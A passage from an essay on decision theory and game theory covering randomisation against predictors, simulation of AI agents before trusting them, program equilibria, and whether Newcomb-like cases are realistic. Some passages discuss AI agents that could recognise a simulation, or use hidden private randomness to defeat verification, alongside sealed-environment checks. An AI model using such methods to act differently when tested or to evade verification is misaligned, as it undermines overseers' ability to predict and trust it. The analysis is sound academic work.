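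A second restriction is that the argument compares acts while holding the mixture fixed. If an EDT agent compares mixtures instead, P(s | d) changes with d, and under the proportional rule the agent prefers to always one-box. But an agent that is already certain of its odds gives every other mixture a probability of zero, so it can't compare mixtures without dividing by zero again. The argument also doesn't cover the letter about termites, where the agent's evidence depends on a forecast of how it will respond to that evidence.

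If an agent knows itself well and has a physical source of randomness, whether it uses CDT or EDT may matter less than whether it evaluates individual acts or whole mixtures. Bell and colleagues found something similar for learning.

### Simulating a robot before trusting it

Some predictors want to know whether they can safely deal with an AI agent. A customer who has the agent's code can run it in advance to see what it does. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies what happens when she has to pay for this simulation and it reveals exactly what the agent will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) examines what changes if the agent has a random source that the simulation can't reproduce.

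In the 2024 paper's example, Bob asks Alice to lend him $100,000 and sends a robot to act for him. If the robot cooperates, it makes a profit of $40,000 and splits it with her. If it defects, it steals her money. The payoffs to Alice and Bob, in thousands of dollars, are:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice can't inspect the robot, Bob does best to send one that defects. She expects this and walks out, so they both get nothing.

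Now suppose that Alice can pay $2,000 to learn exactly what the robot will do. She won't do this every time. If she did, Bob would always send a cooperative robot, and she could save money by trusting it blindly. Let d be the chance that Bob sends a robot that defects, and σ the chance that Alice simulates it instead of trusting it blindly. Simulating and trusting are equally good for Alice when

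20(1 − d) − 2 = 20(1 − d) − 100d

which gives d = 2%. The two kinds of robot are equally good for Bob when 20 = 100(1 − σ), which gives σ = 80%. Alice then expects $17,600 and Bob $20,000. If the simulation cost only $1,000, Alice wouldn't use it any more often, because σ depends only on Bob's payoffs. Bob would instead send half as many defecting robots. The 2023 paper proves that both sides gain from simulation in almost any game where a lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle. The proof assumes that the robot can't recognise a simulation or can't act on the knowledge.

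If the robot has a private random source, the simulation shows Alice only its odds. Let x be its chance of cooperating. Once she has paid for the simulation, she should trust the robot if

20x − 100(1 − x) ≥ 0

which holds when x is at least 83.3%. Bob therefore has no reason to send a robot that always cooperates, since Alice will also trust one that cooperates 83.3% of the time. But then she gains nothing on average from trusting it, and can't recover the $2,000. She needs x to be 85% just to break even. She therefore doesn't simulate, Bob sends a robot that defects, and they are back to getting nothing. Bob's ability to randomise has cost him $20,000.

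Randomising protects a robot from an opponent who can simulate it only if the randomness is inside the robot. Suppose Bob sends a robot to play rock-paper-scissors against Alice, who can simulate it before she moves. She learns nothing useful by simulating a robot that picks its move at random. But if Bob picks at random between three robots that each always play one move, Alice can simulate the one he sends and win.

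This negative result relies on Alice always choosing her best response to whatever she finds. If she could commit to simulating every robot and walking out on any that cooperated less than 95% of the time, Bob would send a 95% robot. She would expect $12,000 after paying for the simulation, and he would expect $24,000. Nobody would believe this threat from an ordinary customer, who would lose money by carrying it out. But Alice could make it credible by sending a robot too and letting Bob read its code.

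### When simulating a randomiser still helps

Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust the robot partially, without the robot knowing. In the 2024 paper, she can register her business somewhere with higher taxes and safer banks. This option is worth 10 to each of them if the robot cooperates. If the robot defects, Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25. She now prefers full trust to partial trust only if

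20x − 100(1 − x) ≥ 10x − 25(1 − x)

which requires x to be at least 88.2%. Bob earns much more from full trust, so he won't go below this figure. At 88.2%, Alice can expect about $5,900 from dealing with the robot, which leaves room for the cost of simulating it.

In the resulting equilibrium, Bob sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and one that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates the robot about 31% of the time. When she does, she gives full trust to the better robot and walks out on the other. Otherwise, she gives partial trust without simulating. Alice expects about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200. Both do better than getting nothing, but worse than when the simulation revealed exactly what the robot would do.

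The example works because the robot can't tell partial trust from full trust. Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can't make both players better off if the simulated player sees the other's move before choosing its own. Bob could then send a robot that cooperated just enough to make one of Alice's options acceptable and treated her badly if she chose any other, so her safer option would no longer limit how much he could exploit her.

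They also identify cases where simulation helps with coordination. Alice and Bob may need to choose the same project as well as trust each other, and by simulating Bob's robot, Alice can learn which project it will choose. In other cases, it helps that the simulation *doesn't* reveal everything. Suppose Bob must put his profits into a password-protected account. If Alice could predict exactly what his robot would do, she could learn the password and steal the money, so Bob would refuse to deal with her. If his robot generates the password with a private random source, he can safely let her simulate it.

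Kovařík and colleagues show that deciding whether simulation helps is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast method that works for every game. Even where simulation adds a better equilibrium, the old one remains, because if Alice expects Bob to send a robot that defects, she has no reason to pay to simulate it. The model also assumes that she learns the odds exactly. If she could run the robot only 100 times, her estimate of an 88.2% chance would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is more than half the gap between a robot that is worth her while and one that isn't.

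### Programs that run each other

If both sides submit programs, each program can simulate the other. Suppose that two players are in a form of the prisoner's dilemma where each can either take $1 or give the other $3. Both do better if both give than if both take, but each gets $1 more by taking, whatever the other does. Now suppose each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it chooses. One way to make giving stable is for both to submit a program that gives if the other program is identical to it and takes otherwise. But if one of the two programs has an extra space, they no longer cooperate.

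A program could instead run the other and copy whatever it does. But if both do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and they never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates without running its opponent with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without running another, and every program above it copies that choice, so both always cooperate. This takes an average of (1 − ε)/ε simulations, or 19 if ε is 5%. Against this program, an opponent that always takes the dollar gets an average of $1.15, compared with $3 for one that cooperates.

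As with the absent-minded driver, every simulation needs to draw a new random number. If each one restarted a generator from the same seed, it would get the same number as the program that called it, so they would either all stop immediately or never stop.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that these programs also cooperate with programs that cooperate if they can prove that their opponent will. In *49*, a podcast interview with Oesterheld, Filan (2026) suggests that simulation is wasteful by comparison, because the programs run each other many times to no purpose when ε is small. Oesterheld agrees, but says that a program could recognise the pattern in advance and draw the number of rounds directly.

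A more serious complaint is that the simulating program cooperates even with an opponent that would cooperate regardless. To exploit such an opponent, the program would have to know what the opponent would do if the program defected. If the program is actually going to cooperate, this brings back the problem of reasoning about an act that won't happen. Filan and Oesterheld find no clean way to define a version of the same program that defects. Oesterheld adds that an unconditional cooperator written by a clever opponent may be a test in which other programs observe how it is treated.

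### Private and shared random numbers

With three players, a small chance of stopping is no longer enough to ensure that the simulations end. If each program runs both of the others with probability 0.95, every simulation starts an average of 1.9 new ones, and their number tends to grow without limit. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve this by giving each program its random numbers as a list. The program stops if the first number is below ε. Otherwise it deletes that number and runs all the programs, including itself, on the rest of the list. If ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.02, all the branches stop at the third number. Many of the simulations are identical, so a program that stores their results can finish in a reasonable time.

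The players may all receive the same public list of random numbers, or each may have a private one. With a public list, all the programs get the same simulated moves. Cooper and colleagues prove that the programs can then sustain any outcome in which every player does better than the worst the others could impose on it. With private lists, each program has to simulate the others using its own numbers, so two programs may get different moves for the same opponent.

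Cooper and colleagues show why this matters with an example of three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. If only one tries to steal the gold, he gets 14 and the others get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a thief, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. Two pirates can therefore punish the third, but only if they act at the same time.

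Suppose that the first pirate's program tries to steal with probability 3/4, using a private random number. Each of the other two programs simulates it with its own random numbers and hires a lawyer whenever the simulation produces a theft, which happens three-quarters of the time. Because the simulations are independent, both programs hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate averages 10.75 gold pieces. If the other two respond by stealing instead, he still averages about 10.66. Either way he gets more than 10, so the agreement to cooperate breaks down. With a public list of random numbers, the other two programs would simulate the same thefts and could punish him at the same time.

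The first pirate might try to avoid this by using a private random source even though a public one is available. Cooper and colleagues therefore have the simulation report whether a program reads its private random numbers, so the others can punish that too. The simulation reports only whether the program reads the numbers, because no method can determine in every case whether the program's choice depends on them.

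Some games don't need shared numbers. If each player's act changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the others do, private lists are enough to sustain almost all the same agreements. But Cooper and colleagues prove that, in general, no programs that work by simulating each other can sustain every agreement without a shared source.

### Giving an agent a random source

An agent that meets someone like Death or the seller of boxes needs random numbers that the other side can't predict. But Bob would rather his robot had none, at least when it decides whether to cooperate, because Alice would then trust it. He could still let it use a private source of random numbers for passwords. An agent that deals with both kinds of people could use a private source only for certain decisions, but the people who want to trust it would have to be able to check which ones.

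The designer must also decide who else gets the agent's random numbers. Two copies of a program that have to pick different tasks need separate sources. The pirates need a shared source, which a public beacon like the one in Colorado could supply. Sharing is dangerous if the other side is hostile, as with the seller who simulates a buyer using the buyer's own random numbers.

Verification is hardest when the agent has to show that it is not using private randomness. The quantum certificates show the opposite, that numbers were unpredictable when the device produced them. An agent built on a language model could pick up unpredictable numbers from a web page, a clock or the load on its server. To rule this out, its developer could run it in a sealed environment with deterministic software, publish an encrypted record of the seed beforehand and reveal the seed afterwards. Anyone with the weights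 and the inputs could then repeat the run and check that nothing else had influenced the choice. This would deter cheating by a developer with a reputation to protect. But Alice has to decide before the robot acts, so she would need the seed in advance, and anyone who obtained it from her could predict the robot too.

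## The objection that these cases are contrived

Many people suspect that a theory of choice has nothing to learn from a seller who reads her customers' minds, or from Death and his appointment book. *Cheating Omega* answers this suspicion in an exchange with its commenters. Its argument starts from three premises:

1. Newcomb-like problems are worth studying because they apply to real agents, such as AIs.
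2. No real predictor is omniscient, but the same reasoning applies to imperfect ones.
3. Quantum random number generators exist, and real agents can use them.

It concludes that a decision theory that can't account for these devices, and use them appropriately, is the wrong theory for the real world.

The conclusion is cautious, because using a device appropriately might mean leaving it alone. Elsewhere the post claims more boldly that something is wrong with any theory that simply one-boxes without first committing to quantum dice, though it later restricts this claim to its own version of the problem. The third premise also needs some care, because a generator may exist but not be available to the agent choosing.

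### Which agent is the default

One commenter treats Newcomb's problem as a logic puzzle in which the predictor's success is part of the setup, so an agent with a quantum generator is an added special case. But *Cheating Omega* argues that real agents are physical and can use any physical process, so they have access to quantum randomness by default, and denying it to them is an extra restriction.

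The post then suggests that the question doesn't matter much, and compares it to the argument over whether Pluto is a planet. People who know all the relevant facts about Pluto can only be arguing about a word. People should likewise be able to discuss both kinds of agent without agreeing on which is the default.

The post separates two games. Game A is the many-worlds version, in which a being knows the quantum state of everything, including the agent's coin. In Game B, the being only predicts better than chance, and the agent has a randomiser that the being can't predict, which might be ordinary dice. The post objects that its critics combine the dice from Game B with the all-knowing being from Game A. It treats Game B as the useful one for thinking about AIs.

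But physics doesn't make Game B the default for AIs. Language models normally use pseudo-random numbers, which a well-informed predictor can reproduce. The post grants that an AI confined to a simulated world might receive a list of numbers prepared in advance, which a simulated predictor could know. It calls this case contrived because a superintelligence that could act on the physical world could build its own generator. Yet developers often test AI systems in isolated environments where they control the inputs, so a program may face some of its most carefully arranged choices under these conditions. A theory for real agents has to cover those with and without a generator, and there is little reason to treat either kind as the default.

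### Adding a coin to the problem

Several commenters objected that the coin changes Newcomb's problem instead of solving it. One wrote that if Omega (the predictor) can't foresee dice, then it isn't Omega. He compared the plan to solving the prisoner's dilemma by tunnelling through the wall with a spoon to hear what the other prisoner says. Whoever set the puzzle could add that a spoon can't dig through the walls, and could also add that Omega prevents any interference with its forecast. *Cheating Omega* replies that it changed the rules deliberately, as its title indicates.

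The objectors are right that the coin doesn't settle the original dispute. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what an agent should do when the predictor can foresee its choice, and the coin prevents the predictor from foreseeing it. But this doesn't make the new problem illegitimate. Nozick evidently thought that randomisers might arise in the original problem, since he specified in a note what the predictor would do about them.

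One commenter pointed out that an agent might have a heart attack and take no boxes, a possibility everyone ignores. Every puzzle leaves something out, which is reasonable as long as including it would hardly change the answer. In Newcomb's problem, a coin adds at most $500 to the million, so leaving it out does little harm. In Death in Damascus, a coin that Death can't foresee raises the chance of survival from almost nothing to one half, so leaving it out removes the agent's best option.

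### Punishment by fiat

Any decision theory can be made to look bad by inventing a case that punishes the people who use it. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* answers the claim that FDT's followers always get the most utility by imagining a government that tortures everyone who thinks FDT is the right view. *Cheating Omega* ends by doing something similar to its own two-coin plan. Omega reveals that it only guesses, by tossing a quantum coin, and that it destroys the universe whenever it guesses wrong. If the agent counts only the branches in which it survives, the two-coin plan is worth $750,250, so the agent does better to take one box and get the million. When the agent protests, Omega replies that it is a thought experiment and can do whatever the agent can imagine.

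The torturers punish believers in FDT for their belief, whatever they do. If stories like this counted against a theory, no theory would survive. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore rest their case against CDT on a voluntary loss. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer loses money by choosing to buy when he could have declined.

This distinction is harder to apply to a predictor who punishes randomising. Some people think a fair predictor should respond only to the act the agent performs, or to repeated samples of it. On this view, a penalty for randomising is as unfair as a penalty for feeling sad while choosing. Others reply that an agent with a chance device chooses its odds, just as an agent without one chooses an act. Similarly, if a maths exam gives marks for working, students plan what working to show, and it becomes part of their answer.

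The second view seems right about the odds an agent uses, and about whether it uses a randomising device at all, because the agent can decide both. An agent facing Nozick's rule can avoid the penalty by taking one box without randomising. The second view doesn't extend to a penalty for believing a theory if the agent would have acted the same way without believing it.

A rule can pass this test and still be arbitrary. Newcomb's predictor has no obvious reason to punish randomising. The seller of boxes does, because she loses money on buyers she can't predict. Alice, who has to decide whether to trust Bob's robot with $100,000, also has a reason to turn down robots that randomise too much. It is reasonable to give little weight to punishments that nobody would have a motive to carry out, but that doesn't apply to the seller or Alice.

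### Whether decision theory has to cover them

A causal theorist might accept that such cases are possible but say that CDT was never meant for them, so they are not a fair test of it. Oesterheld and Conitzer admit that there is little they can say to someone who takes this view, but they doubt that many decision theorists will want to. The Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causal theorists use to show what is distinctive about CDT, so it would be odd to accept Newcomb's problem and rule out the Adversarial Offer.

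One could avoid the inconsistency by ruling out both. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, reports that Jeffrey, who had proposed ratifiability, did something like this in 2004. He no longer considered Newcomb's problem a real decision problem, and compared such problems to Escher's drawing of a staircase that looks possible at each step but that nobody could build. But CDT's defenders could then no longer cite two-boxing as a success.

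A theory's limited scope also does less harm if people can tell when they have gone beyond it. A driver can see the river ahead, but a CDT buyer gets no warning, because the usual calculation can still be done and favours buying a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer say that even if CDT doesn't apply, they would still want some theory that gives good advice to predictable agents, such as computer programs.

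Game theory might be that theory. Nicolas Macé points out that a problem with a perfect predictor is equivalent to a Stackelberg game, in which the agent (the leader) moves first, and the predictor (the follower) sees the move and makes its best response. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) quotes a correspondent with a similar view. He thinks people fail to formalise problems with very good predictors, rather than having the wrong decision theories, and that game theorists would get the right answers if someone specified the problems in more detail.

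A defender of a modified version of FDT took this further in July 2026 by separating two kinds of predictor. The first forecasts what the agent will do without telling the agent, as in Newcomb's problem. The second works out what the agent *would* do in a situation that may never arise, which turns the problem into a game. For example, suppose criminals encrypt a company's data and demand a ransom only if they expect the company to pay. They will usually leave alone a company that would refuse, but occasionally they will misjudge one, and it will lose its data by refusing. CDT recommends paying once the attack has happened, while FDT recommends refusing even then. On this account, CDT's supporters are judging the unlucky case and FDT's supporters the whole policy. Game theorists have long had the same argument about whether to honour a commitment that is no longer beneficial, and calling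 either choice "rational" doesn't settle it.

Treating the predictor as a player is useful because it gives the predictor a motive. A predictor who wants to forecast correctly will behave like the one in *Cheating Omega*, and one who wants to make money will behave like the seller. But the agent still has to choose, whether the problem belongs to decision theory or game theory. Standard game theory usually assumes that players can randomise without penalty and that nobody can foresee the result. Without these assumptions a game may have no equilibrium, so game theory offers little guidance in some of the cases where the agent most needs it.

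Part of the dispute may be about what decision theory is for. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks academics show little interest in theories like FDT largely because they care about different questions and use words like "right" differently. People who build agents don't need to resolve this. Their program will do something when it meets a predictor, and they want to know what it should do.

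### How often such cases arise

You might agree that one-boxing is correct and still follow CDT, because nobody is likely to offer you Newcomb's boxes and so you can expect to lose very little by being wrong. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite discussions of this argument by David Gauthier in 1989 and Ahmed in 2014. *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?* likewise argues that the theories rarely disagree in realistic cases, and that people can often deal with those cases by changing some other part of the problem's description. For instance, someone who keeps a burdensome promise might seem to be confirming a forecast that others have already made about their honesty. But if other people will hear about it, keeping the promise also protects the person's reputation, and CDT can recommend it on that ground alone.

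According to Schwarz's *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, the only realistic examples Ahmed accepts are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, following a suggestion Lewis made in 1979. If the two players think alike, each player's choice is evidence about the other's, so EDT recommends cooperating while CDT recommends defecting. Schwarz thinks even Newcomb's own problem isn't especially unrealistic, because the agent only has to *believe* that someone has predicted its choice. The same applies to randomising. Until it loses, an agent that wrongly believes its pseudo-random numbers are secret will think they protect it as well as a real coin would.

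Other writers have looked for examples in public life. According to Yudkowsky (2016), in *Newcomblike decision problems*, voting is perhaps the most realistic example, because a large electorate probably includes some people who are similar to you. Broome (1989), in *An economic Newcomb problem*, finds a perfect practical example in the theory of rational expectations, on which firms and workers anticipate what the government will do and set prices and wages to match. Suppose that a government gains 1 by printing money, whatever people expect, and loses 3 if they expect it to print. Once they have formed their expectations, printing is always better by 1. But if they forecast correctly, a government that prints gets −2 and one that doesn't gets 0.

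Critics say that perfect mind-readers don't exist. Soares makes the boldest claim in reply, arguing in *Newcomblike problems are the norm* that most of the problems people face in real life are Newcomb-like. "Most" is hard to believe, since reputation explains so much of how people treat each other. But he is right that the predictor doesn't have to be perfect. People constantly act on guesses about what others will do, and many of those guesses are better than chance.

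Rock-paper-scissors provides good evidence of this, because most players follow patterns that an opponent can exploit, even though being unpredictable would help them win. The successful program that Oesterheld and Conitzer mention learned partly from data on other players. A seller might similarly predict a new customer's first purchase by studying earlier customers. However, the players probably had little at stake and might have tried harder if they had been playing for money.

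Even a small advantage is enough to make a profit. Suppose that a friend beats you in 40% of rounds and you win 30%. Your friend now offers to pay you $6 whenever you win if you pay $5 whenever you lose. By accepting, you would lose an average of

0.4 × $5 − 0.3 × $6 = $0.20 per round

A CDT player would accept. Each move is worth $6 times the probability that the friend plays the move it beats, minus $5 times the probability that the friend plays the move that beats it. The values of the three moves add up to $6 − $5 = $1, so at least one move must look worth 33 cents or more. If you could pick your moves with a die that your friend couldn't predict, you would make 33 cents a round on average. If you couldn't, you should decline. This bet is ordinary, and it has the same structure as the Adversarial Offer.

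The number of such offers also depends on who might accept them. Newcomb's predictor gives money away, so few people will volunteer for the role. The seller makes a profit, which is the incentive Oesterheld and Conitzer warn about. That incentive would be larger if the buyers were software. If a company used thousands of copies of one program, a seller could practise on one copy and then make the offer to the rest.

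Chance already has a role in at least one serious conflict. A commenter on *Cheating Omega* observes that a country can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, because it would destroy itself, but it can create a real risk that war will break out without anybody choosing it. His example is the troops stationed in Berlin during the Cold War, who couldn't have defended the city but made a wider war more likely if the Soviet Union attacked. He adds that this relies more on uncertainty than on true randomness, but that uncertainty is almost as effective.

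The objection that these cases are rare is strongest against the case of the merchant in Damascus, because few real opponents could predict how the man breaks a tie but not how the coin lands. It is much weaker against the general claim that agents meet people who can partly predict them.

### Blaming the predictor

A different complaint is that the predictor is contrived. *Against Newcomb* (2025) mocks the idea that anything in ordinary life resembles Newcomb's problem. It prefers the philosopher Terry Horgan's version as a decision problem, but argues that this version could never occur. Anyone who wants to defeat a predictor can toss a fair coin, so no predictor can guarantee to do better than chance against everybody. If the agent has a coin, the story therefore contradicts itself and leaves no puzzle to solve.

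A commenter on *Is Omega Impossible?* asks whether the problem wouldn't be much the same if the predictor were right only 99% of the time. That answers the objection that no predictor is perfect, but not the objection that players could toss a coin, since nobody can be right about a fair toss 99% of the time either. A better answer is that the predictor's record may be excellent because hardly any players tossed a coin.

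The predictor could also turn away people it can't predict accurately. *Cheating Omega* mentions an Omega that does this. Anyone who wanted the million would then have a reason to be more predictable, for example by not bringing a coin to flip and making sure Omega knew that.

Having a coin doesn't make an agent unpredictable unless the agent is willing to toss it. A CDT agent in Newcomb's problem has no wish to, and neither does an EDT agent under the proportional rule, so both could have a quantum generator and still be easy to predict. The coin therefore doesn't remove the puzzle, because a predictor can also foresee whether the agent will toss it.

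Some people go further and argue that if someone can predict what you will do however hard you try to stop them, you aren't choosing freely, so it makes no sense to ask what you should choose. This would rule out too much. A chess program selects its move by comparing the alternatives, even though anyone with a copy of the program can predict it. Its programmer can still sensibly ask which way of comparing moves is best.

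### An answer need not be a coin

These replies support the claim that a theory for real agents must cover choices where a chance device is available. They don't show that the theory should always recommend using the device, and only some of the realistic examples support using it.

Take the government that is tempted to print money. Let p be the probability that it prints, and suppose that people adjust wages and prices in proportion to p. The government's expected result is then

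p − 3p = −2p

so it should never print, and a random policy would only make things worse. If people ignored any probability below one half, the government could gain by printing slightly less than half the time. But firms that lose money when they are surprised have good reason to respond to smaller probabilities too.

Voting can favour the opposite answer. Suppose a candidate has 1,000 supporters who all reason alike, and needs 300 of their votes to win. If they all stay at home, the candidate loses, and if they all vote, 700 of them have made an unnecessary trip. If each votes with probability 0.35, using separate random numbers, about 350 will turn up, and the chance that fewer than 300 do is less than 0.1%. Randomising is better here than either pure policy, as it was for the two copies of a program that had to pick different tasks.

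Requiring a decision theory to give an answer is a modest demand, but not every theory meets it. CDT with ratifiability gives no answer when the seller of boxes punishes randomising, although the buyer could keep his money. EDT may have no best option against the predictor in *Cheating Omega*. That failure is less serious, because an agent that two-boxes with probability 0.499 has an expected payoff within a dollar of the upper limit.

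Orthodox CDT does handle agents that can randomise, since it permits using a free coin when the options are tied and rejects using one that carries a fee. So the existence of quantum generators is not by itself an objection to CDT. A critic also has to show that CDT's answer is wrong, for instance by persuading people that the man in Damascus should pay the merchant.
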